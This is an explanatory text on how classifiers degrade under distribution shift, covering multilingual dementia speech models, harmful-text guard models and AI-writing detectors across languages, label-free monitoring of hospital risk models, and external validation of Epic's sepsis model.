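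Vocabulary and grammar matter once a classifier uses transcripts. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) came closest to changing only these. Its Arabic and Hindi transcripts are translations of the English Pitt interviews, so the people, picture and diagnoses stay largely the same. Training on other languages instead of the target language lowered F1 from 85% to 76% for English, from 82% to 71% for Arabic and from 82% to 61% for Hindi. If F1 refers to the dementia class, labelling everyone as having dementia would give about 72% on the full English and Arabic sets and 77% on the Hindi one, so with training on other languages, only the English score exceeds this baseline. Translations also differ from what Arabic- or Hindi-speaking patients would say, because a translator has to decide what to do with each hesitation and unfinished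 phrase.

The same paper reports an F1 of 96% for Chinese and presents it as a sign of universal markers of decline. But its Chinese corpus contains no healthy speakers, so a program that diagnosed dementia in everyone would have scored 100%.

Automatic transcripts can be much less accurate in some languages than in others. *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) checked samples of them and found 13 errors (wrong, missing or extra words) per 100 words in English, 35 in Spanish and 86 in Mandarin. The Mandarin figure comes from only nine recordings and may be partly an artefact, because written Mandarin has no spaces and the software has to decide where words end. A classifier that looks for repeated or misused words could count transcription errors as the patient's. Both models in the study had lower sensitivity for Spanish speakers (44% to 48%, averaged over three diagnoses)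 than for English speakers (57% to 62%), although bad transcripts are only one possible reason. Results for Mandarin speakers can't be compared fairly with these, because every Mandarin speaker in the data had mild cognitive impairment and a model could make the diagnosis from the language alone.

Picture-description tests also need to change for speakers of other languages. The standard picture for English speakers shows a boy stealing cookies, and Chou and colleagues replaced it with Taiwanese scenes to reduce cultural bias. DementiaBank's *Mandarin Chou Corpus* describes one of them as a night market where people play dice to win sausages. A classifier trained on the cookie picture may have learned that healthy people mention the stool, which doesn't apply to the night market. The TAUKADIAL Challenge likewise used three pictures for English speakers and three different ones for Chinese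 speakers, so the picture also reveals which language the speaker used.

The diagnosis used as the label can also differ. In TAUKADIAL, a neuropsychologist diagnosed MCI in the American volunteers from reported memory problems and test scores, among other criteria. The Taiwanese diagnoses relied on a clinical rating and a brain scan showing shrinkage. Scores on a common 30-point test of thinking and memory also varied more among the Chinese speakers (standard deviation 4.1 points) than among the English speakers (1.3 points). "MCI" may therefore have meant a different degree of impairment in each country, which would be concept shift.

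Normal speech also depends on schooling. In Chou and colleagues' study, healthy speakers averaged 13.7 years of education and patients 10.0, so some of the difference in their language may be due to schooling rather than Alzheimer's disease. A clinic needs to know how healthy local people of the same age and education describe its pictures before it can tell whether a patient's description is unusual. To measure the effect of language itself, researchers could record bilingual patients and healthy volunteers in both languages at one clinic, with the same microphone and pictures, so that each person's diagnosis and schooling are the same in both recordings.

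## Harmful-text filters and AI-writing detectors on unfamiliar writers

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model, called a moderation classifier or guard model, to label users' requests and the chatbot's replies as safe or harmful. Test sets for these classifiers usually contain hundreds of items per language, so chance affects the results less than in the speech studies, many of which had only a few dozen people. But the labels are less certain, because no laboratory test can establish that a message is harmful, and what counts as harmful depends on a policy that may differ between countries.

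### How a filter learns to read many languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an open filter for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million come from WildGuardMix, a collection of English requests and replies that the team machine-translated into the other languages. The remaining 0.43 million are real conversations with chatbots. Language models helped label the English items, and each translation kept the label of its original. The team then fine-tuned existing language models to write a verdict. The probability the fine-tuned model assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as a score.

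All the content in the translated part was originally in English, though English makes up only about a seventeenth of that part if every language received the same items. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the exact mix of 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard, a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba: 26.6% Chinese, 21.9% English, 9.9% Korean, and between 2.5% and 5.4% for each of ten other languages. All remaining languages share 5.6%, although the filter supports 119 languages and dialects.

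A harmful-text filter built on a multilingual model can score languages with few or no labelled examples because the underlying model was already trained on text in many languages. In that training, the model learns to predict words from their context. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar representations, and names, numbers, borrowed words and mixed-language pages link one language to another. A question and its translation therefore tend to have similar representations, so a boundary between safe and harmful text learned from English examples also separates many Spanish ones. These links are weaker for languages with less training text.

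WildGuard, a filter whose safety training used the English WildGuardMix, performs far worse in Arabic than in English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic and harmless prompts, the Qwen report lists its F1 as 93.9% in English, 80.6% in Chinese, 80.3% in Spanish and 17.3% in Arabic. If all its Arabic flags were correct, it would have caught only about a tenth of the harmful prompts. PolyGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard, which had Arabic training examples, reached 84.9% and 88.4% in Arabic.

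The share of harmful examples in training affects how strict a filter is. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the filter began to pass some borderline items it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to create a third label, "controversial", for items that a stricter and a more lenient version labelled differently. Users can count these items as harmful (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On RTP-LX, switching from strict to loose lowers the largest model's F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English and from 88.4% to 43.5% in Arabic. Evidently, much more of the harmful text is labelled controversial in Arabic than in English, so loose mode is more lenient in Arabic.

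### Misses and false alarms in eleven languages

When a filter misses harmful text, it leaves someone unprotected, and when it raises a false alarm, it silences someone who did nothing wrong. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured the two errors separately in eleven languages, using test sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The harmful sentences are hateful but contain no slurs or swearing. The harmless ones resemble hate speech on the surface, for example because they quote an insult to object to it.

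The table shows six of the languages, each with 138 to 145 hateful items. Native annotators' balanced accuracy on the same sentences measures how clear the items are to people.

| Language | Harmless items | Qwen3Guard 8B: false alarms / misses | AUC | PolyGuard: false alarms / misses | AUC | Native annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 973 | 26.2% / 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% / 0.7% | 0.87 | 99% |
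| Spanish | 419 | 30.5% / 9.3% | 0.81 | 63.5% / 4.3% | 0.82 | 93% |
| Mandarin | 418 | 23.0% / 24.3% | 0.80 | 61.2% / 5.7% | 0.77 | 85% |
| Polish | 418 | 31.1% / 18.6% | 0.77 | 63.9% / 2.9% | 0.79 | 95% |
| Arabic | 882 | 28.7% / 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% / 15.9% | 0.59 | 86% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 418 | 19.9% / 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% / 40.0% | 0.54 | 92% |

Both filters perform close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, where native speakers do well. Changing the cut-off would not help much, because the AUCs show that the filters rank texts poorly. PolyGuard's training data include both languages, but the Hindi is probably mostly in Devanagari script, while people often type Hindi in Latin letters online. Hindi has the lowest false-alarm rate of the eleven languages with both filters, so measuring only false alarms would suggest that the filters treat Hindi speakers best.

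A larger model barely helped in Arabic and Hindi. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8B version, the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stays at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average over the other nine languages rises from 0.65 to 0.81.

Some of the gap between the best and worst language is due to chance. The hateful items also come from only about 20 sentence templates per language, so they provide less information than the same number of independent items would. Sabadin and colleagues estimated the gap expected from chance by shuffling whole templates between languages. For Qwen3Guard 8B's misses, the observed gap was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected from chance. For its false alarms, the observed gap was 11.2 points and the expected gap was 11.6, so there is no evidence of unequal treatment there.

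The harmless items were designed to be difficult, so the false-alarm rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience. Both filters were also tested outside their main task, which is judging requests to a chatbot. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds systems for detecting harmful behaviour and would benefit if the field adopted the researchers' view that filters rely too much on vocabulary.

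### Translated and natively written tests

The results for Arabic are very different on PolyGuard's own test. The test has 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, about 284 of them with a harmful reply. On the test's replies, the Qwen report lists PolyGuard's F1 as 77.7% in English and 77.2% in Arabic, with Chinese and Russian lowest at 70.4%.

All the test items are translations from English, so the content and label stay the same while the language changes, much as the cough study recorded the same people on several devices. A drop in performance then measures how well the filter handles the language, provided that the translation is good and the label still applies. To check this, Kumar and colleagues asked three people per item to label 50 items in each language, both in English and in translation. The majority labels for the two versions nearly always matched (an agreement of 0.94,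 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while agreement between annotators was only 0.46. Translation apparently changes the labels less than switching annotators does, although seeing both versions may have encouraged people to give the same answer twice. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes an automatic check that translates each item back into English and compares the safety labels of the two English versions.

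Translated tests contain only harms that English-language authors thought of. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) therefore defines 25 types of harm for each country from local institutions, platforms and laws. Natively written tests are closer to what people in a country write, but their items differ between languages, so the test may be harder in one language than another. Having native annotators label the items partly checks for this. In French, their balanced accuracy was only 70%, because they labelled over half of the supposedly harmless items hateful.

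The most useful comparison, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), pairs every item in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese with an English version. Some items are translated from existing English benchmarks. Others are safe and harmful requests about local topics, written by native speakers. The rest ask for content that encourages things people in the country consider wrong or unwise, such as breaking a taboo. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for requests.

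| Items | Number per language | Qwen3Guard 8B, English → local | PolyGuard, English → local | Average loss, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English benchmarks | 600 | 94.1 → 90.6 | 92.2 → 85.2 | 5.7 points |
| Natively written, local topics | 420–480 | 96.3 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 94.9 | 6.1 points |
| Local taboos | 215 | 55.0 → 45.9 | 53.8 → 41.0 | 5.4 points |

Scores fell about six points when the language changed, whether the items were translated or native, so native writing alone does not make a test harder for these filters. The filters also did well on items that mentioned local festivals, landmarks and politicians when the intent was clear. Scores fell about 36 points when the content changed from general harms to local taboos, and by the same amount in English. A filter can evidently process the language of a request and still fail to flag content that people in Myanmar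 or Thailand would object to.

The 36-point fall probably overstates that weakness. Annotators called many of the taboo items "sensitive", and the benchmark counts sensitive requests as safe, which lowers the share of harmful items. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on that share, as in the appendicitis study, so it falls too. For replies, where the benchmark counts sensitive items as harmful, the fall was only 21 points. The six-point loss from the change of language is not affected, because both versions of an item have the same label.

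### Different rules for what counts as harmful

Poor coverage of a language is mainly an input problem, and more text in that language should help. Local taboos involve concept shift, because the same request can be acceptable in one country and harmful in another. People in the same country can also disagree about what is harmful. In Thailand, insulting the royal family is a crime but criticising it is legal, and Thai annotators disagreed about whether such criticism was safe.

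Tasawong and colleagues told three general language models to consider the country's norms. Scores on the taboo requests in local languages rose by 7.3 points for a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, but fell by 2.7 points for Llama 3.3 and 1.5 points for GPT-4o. The instruction seems to help only a model whose training already covered the norms.

Another approach is to give the filter the rule itself. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from 17 laws and policy documents in 13 jurisdictions and had language models write requests directly in each language. The test set has 20,000 items, and the rates below combine all 13 language settings.

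| Filter | Rule supplied | Simple requests: caught / false alarms | Requests in local institutional settings: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | No | 44% / 6% | 4% / 0% |
| PolyGuard | No | 67% / 22% | 21% / 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% |

The first two filters appear to perform very badly, but some of the rules cover how organisations develop and deploy AI, and the filters' makers may not have intended them to enforce such rules. Missing a violation of one of these rules is weak evidence that a filter handles Turkish or Korean badly. Much of gpt-oss-safeguard's advantage probably comes from being given the rule, but it is also the largest of the three, and the table does not include a run without the rule. The labels are also uncertain, since people who checked a sample agreed with them 81.6% of the time.

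Rules about harmful text also differ within English. On Aegis, an English benchmark with a strict policy, Qwen3Guard 8B has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark, the order reverses, with 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. The Qwen team's headline average of 90.0% for English requests uses the better mode for each benchmark, but when a filter is in use, there is no way to tell in advance which policy applies to the next message. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86%.

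*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes another open filter, gives a rough estimate of how often apparent errors come from the benchmark. Its developers checked 3,107 errors by an earlier version against their own written policy and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to policy differences, with some errors in both groups. Developers have an interest in blaming the benchmark, but even by their count two-thirds of the errors were the filter's.

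### Why benchmark precision does not carry over to live traffic

Harmful items make up between 16.7% and 57.4% of each of the six English benchmarks used to test HaloGuard 2.0. On WildGuardTest, which has 1,689 replies and the lowest share of harmful ones, HaloGuard 2.0 missed about 85 harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 69 safe ones, so its precision was 74%. Harmful items are surely much rarer in most chatbot traffic, though companies seldom publish the rate. If 1% of replies were harmful, to use an illustrative figure, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 13%. Precision would fall because there would be many more safe replies to flag wrongly for each harmful one, which is also why it fell with the rare artery on knee scans.

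The real precision could well be better, because live traffic differs from WildGuardTest in more than the share of harmful replies. Many of the safe replies in WildGuardTest answer requests that sound harmful, whereas live traffic contains far more questions about recipes and spreadsheets. If the false-alarm rate fell from 4.9% to 0.5% on such traffic, precision would be about 58%. A company can measure precision directly by having people check a random sample of flagged messages in each language. To estimate misses, it would also need a large sample of unflagged messages, since nearly all of them would be harmless.

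### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers and editors use a related kind of classifier to decide whether a person or a program wrote a text. Many of these detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their texts have low perplexity. Text written in a second language may also have low perplexity, because the writers use a smaller vocabulary and familiar phrases.

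*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, the detectors were almost always right about the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

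This difference is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. All the TOEFL essays came from one Chinese educational forum, and the two groups also differed in age, topic and purpose. The essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. Flags also became more common when the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, although those texts were then partly machine-written. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin responded that it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, below its recommended minimum.

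*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a far larger sample of 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, mostly academic, with a median length of 950 words. A native speaker had edited each document, so the researchers could compare two versions with the same author and content. They ran 13 public detectors with their standard settings. The table shows false alarms for ten of them on documents from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as written without AI.

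| Detector | Original text | After editing by a native speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

In these results, not all detectors were biased against non-native writers, and four hardly ever flagged the original texts. Editing raised false alarms for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which suggests that awkward English is not the usual cause. Newer detectors are not always better, since LastDE+ dates from 2025 and still flagged a fifth of the originals. The exact effects of editing are uncertain because the paper gives two different values for the same period. For MAGE, the fall is 9.1 points in one table and 13.0 in another.

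The study can't show which detectors are good, because it contains no texts known to be machine-written, and a detector that labeled every text human would have no false alarms. A detector that flags 100% of texts probably has a badly placed cut-off and would flag native writers' papers too. The study also has no unedited papers by native speakers, so it can't measure the gap between native and non-native writers that Liang and colleagues reported. Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company whose documents the researchers used.

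A university could check a detector on its own students by running it on essays they handed in before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and reporting the results separately for native and non-native speakers. If it flagged none of 300 essays by non-native speakers, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate would run from 0% to 1.3%. The university would also need AI-written essays on the same topics to test whether the detector catches AI writing.

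## Hospital risk models in use: noticing a harmful shift before outcomes arrive

Hospitals use risk models to predict which patients will die or develop a serious complication, but they learn only later whether each prediction was right. Meanwhile, a laboratory may replace a test, or a different kind of patient may start to arrive. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such changes in Toronto using only the incoming records.

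### Seven hospitals in Toronto

The records cover 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of five academic and two community hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Once a day, starting 24 hours after admission, a neural network for sequential data estimated each patient's probability of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. It used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

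The team looked for shifts between age groups, between the sexes, between academic and community hospitals, and between periods. Some periods differed because of COVID-19, and others because a hospital had changed its use of a blood test: troponin (for heart damage), BNP (for heart failure) or D-dimer (for clots). The monitoring works like this:

1. Choose reference patients, such as those from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and a group of new patients.
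2. Run the model on both groups and keep only its predicted risk of death. This reduces each record to a single number, as in black box shift estimation.
3. Compare the two sets of risks with a two-sample test, which asks whether chance alone could explain the difference between them.
4. Repeat the test with more and more new patients to see how many it needs to detect the shift.
5. In daily use, test the patients of the last 14 days and raise an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen limit.

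The test in the third step is maximum mean discrepancy. For reference patients s and s′ and new patients t and t′, it calculates

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

where k measures how similar two patients' risks are, from 1 for identical risks down towards 0. If both groups have the same distribution of risks, the averages cancel. A standard way to get the p-value is to shuffle the patients between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

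The alarm responded to patients from nursing homes and to younger age groups, but not to patients' sex. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015 without causing a detectable shift. At another hospital, changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests did cause shifts, one in 2015 and one in 2018, though the paper is inconsistent about which came first. The pandemic period as a whole did not differ detectably from earlier years, but the 14-day test detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

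### Losses in some groups and a gain in another

Subasri and colleagues then used the recorded deaths to check how the shifts had affected the model.

| Shift | Patients | Change in AUC | Change in area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| From community to academic hospitals | 65 or older | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| From community to academic hospitals | Younger | +0.07 | −0.26 |
| BNP and D-dimer testing | Respiratory diseases | −0.12 | −0.26 |
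| BNP testing | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| BNP testing | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| D-dimer testing | Digestive diseases | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer testing | Cancers and other tumours | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| D-dimer testing | Circulatory diseases | −0.09 | −0.22 |

When the model moved from community to academic hospitals, it ranked younger patients' risks better, but the area under the precision-recall curve for those patients fell sharply. A lower death rate among them could cause the drop, because the area depends on the share of positive cases. Transfer from academic to community hospitals produced no detectable shift.

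The largest losses are less certain than the published standard deviations suggest. Those come from training the network five times with different starting weights, so they don't include the random variation that comes from having few deaths in a subgroup. The paper also picks these groups from a longer list of diagnoses, and the biggest changes on such a list are partly luck.

### What retraining recovered

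Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both kinds of hospital. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, but the standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04 are too large to tell the two gains apart. Fine-tuning helped one kind of hospital at the other's expense, and performance at academic hospitals fell steadily as more community data was added. One academic hospital got its best result when another academic hospital's data was left out.

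The team also simulated a model that updates itself while in use. Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Retraining requires outcomes, even though the alarm doesn't, so the best version used data from the previous 60 days to allow for delays in recording deaths. Training for too long at each update erased what the network had learned earlier.

According to the paper, updating the model during the pandemic improved the AUC by 0.44 over a model left unchanged, but this is probably a misprint. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower, and nothing else in the study suggests so large a drop. A gain of 0.044 would fit the other results. The researchers also seem to have chosen the update settings on the same months they used to measure the gain, which would somewhat overstate it.

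### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

Suppose an alarm monitors a model's inputs and predicted risks for changes. The model misclassifies 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, so its error rate is 12.5% when the two groups are the same size. If younger patients become 80% of admissions, the error rate falls to 8%, but the alarm will probably sound because the predicted risks have changed. If instead a new drug halves the death rate among patients with the same test results as before, every predicted risk becomes twice what it should be, but the alarm will not sound because neither the inputs nor the predictions have changed.

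Whether an alarm sounds also depends on the number of patients. If the average predicted risk rises from 10% to 11%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing two groups of 100 patients will usually miss the change, while comparing two groups of 1,000 will detect it more often than not. Testing every day adds false alarms. At the p-value threshold of 0.01 that worked best in Toronto, the 18 months of simulated monitoring would produce five or six days of alarms by chance even if nothing had changed.

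*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) similarly criticizes tests that check each input separately, because they ignore the model and so can be too sensitive. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead base their alarm on disagreement between models. If two models fit the training data equally well but give different answers for a new patient, one of them must be wrong. A shift that leaves them in agreement is less likely to matter. They tested the method on a large set of internal medicine records and reported few false alarms under harmless shifts. The method would not detect the effect of the new drug either, since all the models would overestimate the risk together.

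### Which kind of shift?

An alarm is more useful if it shows what to fix. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues resamples the reference data to match the estimated class share of the new data, and it has three possible results.

| After matching the class share | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The images no longer differ | Prevalence shift |
| The images still differ, but a difference in the model's outputs has disappeared | Mixed shift |
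| The images still differ, and matching has not removed a difference in outputs | Covariate shift |

The tests used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, with shifts created by resampling public collections. With 500 images (or 250 mammography exams), the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of covariate shifts caused by a change of scanner or site. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and the method got 85% of them right with 1,000 images. It is likely to make errors when new images raise the model's scores. The estimated class share will then be too high, and matching that share can remove the difference in outputs, so the method wrongly reports a change in prevalence.

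The experiments also show a weakness in monitoring outputs alone, as the Toronto team did. Tests on outputs were the best at detecting prevalence shifts, but on chest X-rays they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. Tests on self-supervised representations detected 85% of these changes with 250 images. The Toronto team worked with hospital records rather than images, but its alarm would also miss a change that doesn't affect the distribution of predicted risks.

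### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital would rather know how accurate its model still is than whether something has changed. Several methods estimate that accuracy from patients whose outcomes are not yet known, and each method relies on its own assumption.

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Estimate the new class share and combine it with the old sensitivity and specificity | Label shift |
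| Weight the labelled source cases to resemble the target, then measure accuracy on them | Covariate shift, with every kind of target case present at the source |
| Average the model's confidence on target cases | The model's probabilities are still calibrated |
| Count the target cases above a confidence threshold | Confidence above the threshold still goes with correct answers at the same overall rate |

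If pᵢ is the predicted probability of a positive label for case i, the third method estimates accuracy on m target cases as

(1/m) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 would give an estimated accuracy of 75%. The fourth method, from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, uses a confidence threshold. If a model classifies 85% of held-out source cases correctly, the threshold is the confidence level that 85% of those cases exceed. The proportion of target cases above that threshold is the estimated accuracy on the target cases.

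Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether a model's confidence stays reliable from one collection of chest X-rays to another. They trained two networks on CheXpert, from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. AUCs fell by 7 to 13 points, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the CheXpert test set had only 202 images. On MIMIC-CXR, one network's probabilities were off by an average of about 2 points for collapsed lung and 18 points for fluid around the lungs. Estimating that network's accuracy by averaging its confidence could therefore be nearly correct for collapsed lung but wrong by up to 18 points for fluid.

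Some of that error may come from the labels. The team counted uncertain reports as positive in the training data but left them out of the test data.

They also tried temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a constant T chosen on source data. It barely changed the calibration error, and it raised the average confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of network and condition, for example from 72% to 76%. All four increases follow from T being below 1, since dividing by such a number raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. At T = 0.75, a probability of 88% becomes 93%. Still, the experiment shows that a correction fitted at one site can shift confidence in the wrong direction at another.

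### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of many US hospitals, built a model to predict sepsis, using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, *Healthcare Innovation* reported. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The best-known independent test came three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the cut-off studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

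Part of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis. One of the study's researchers said in a University of Michigan news item, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise.

A sepsis model's measured performance can depend a lot on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later ran a newer version of the model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to doctors. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used.

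In a single study, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, a spread that definitions cannot explain. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) list these results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and calculate an average AUC of 0.65 over all published tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The link with sepsis rates comes mostly from two hospitals with rates of 12%, which had the two lowest AUCs, and there is little relation between sepsis rate and AUC among the other seven.

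In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it locally.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
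| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Comparing these AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would be misleading because the new study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, and they are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The original version, run silently on the same patients at the four systems, reached 0.65 to 0.84, so the second version is better, but the improvement is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

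The cut-offs differ so much that no hospital could safely borrow another's. Doctors' reactions to the alerts also complicate the test. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert can appear correct because it prompted those orders. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

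### Models that travelled better

Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a ward patient may need intensive care or die, did about as well elsewhere as Epic had reported. Patel and colleagues calculate an average AUC of 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80, though individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, had even better results with a logistic regression at two Boston hospitals. The model had an AUC of 0.927 when trained at Massachusetts General and tested at Beth Israel Deaconess, and 0.968 in the other direction, the same as when the team trained on both. But its label records whether a doctor's note affirms that the patient has heart failure, not a future outcome, and its most influential inputs are phrases such as "CHF" and "congestive heart failure"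 in that same note. Doctors at both hospitals use those words in the same way, so p(y|x) hardly changes. With billing codes alone, the AUC was only 0.646 even on the combined data. The test was also a little easier than a real move to a new hospital, because the team appears to have chosen its keywords using notes from both.

How well models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, depended on the kind of model, the hospital and how far ahead the model had to predict. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model at Ilsan Hospital in South Korea, then tested them at another Korean hospital in Chuncheon and on intensive-care patients in Boston. The table gives AUCs for three of the models.

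| Model | Data up to | Ilsan | Chuncheon | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Onset | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| Convolutional network | Onset | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 |
| Boosted trees | Onset | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 |
| Transformer | 72 hours before | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| Convolutional network | 72 hours before | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Boosted trees | 72 hours before | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |

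The paper's summary says that deep learning substantially outperformed the simpler models on outside data, but this is true only of Boston. In Chuncheon, the boosted trees did better than every neural network at 72 hours. (The first author works for AITRICS, a company.)

The Boston results at onset may be inflated. Patients with kidney injury had to have at least 72 hours of data before it began, while others needed only 12, and the typical stay in Boston was 1.6 days. A network that reads whole sequences could have identified many of the cases from their longer records alone. The models' inputs at onset probably also included the rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, that defines the condition. As with heart failure, a model transfers more easily to a new hospital when its inputs nearly contain the answer.

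### One broad test or a test at every hospital

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's first sepsis model before an outside team published a large test of it, which is a strong reason to test earlier. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) calls external validation necessary unless the development data represent the target population well. It recommends using a representative sample of that population, with the same variables and outcome definition.

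*All models are local* points out that researchers usually choose outside datasets because they are available, and that a model's success on one or two of them is weak evidence that it will work at a third hospital. Many models also rely on "operational inputs", which reflect how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's biology. The paper argues that a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai should arouse suspicion. It recommends first running a model in silent mode at each hospital, comparing its predictions with what happens, adjusting it to local data and repeating the check regularly.

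The two positions overlap, because an external test on the population where a hospital will use the model is also a local test. They differ on what to conclude from a test elsewhere. The sepsis results support testing cut-offs locally, since the right cut-off was 14 for Michigan and 37 for Emory. Silent testing also prevents alerts from affecting care in ways that make them look correct, and it would reveal a change like the new drug, which monitoring without outcomes cannot detect.

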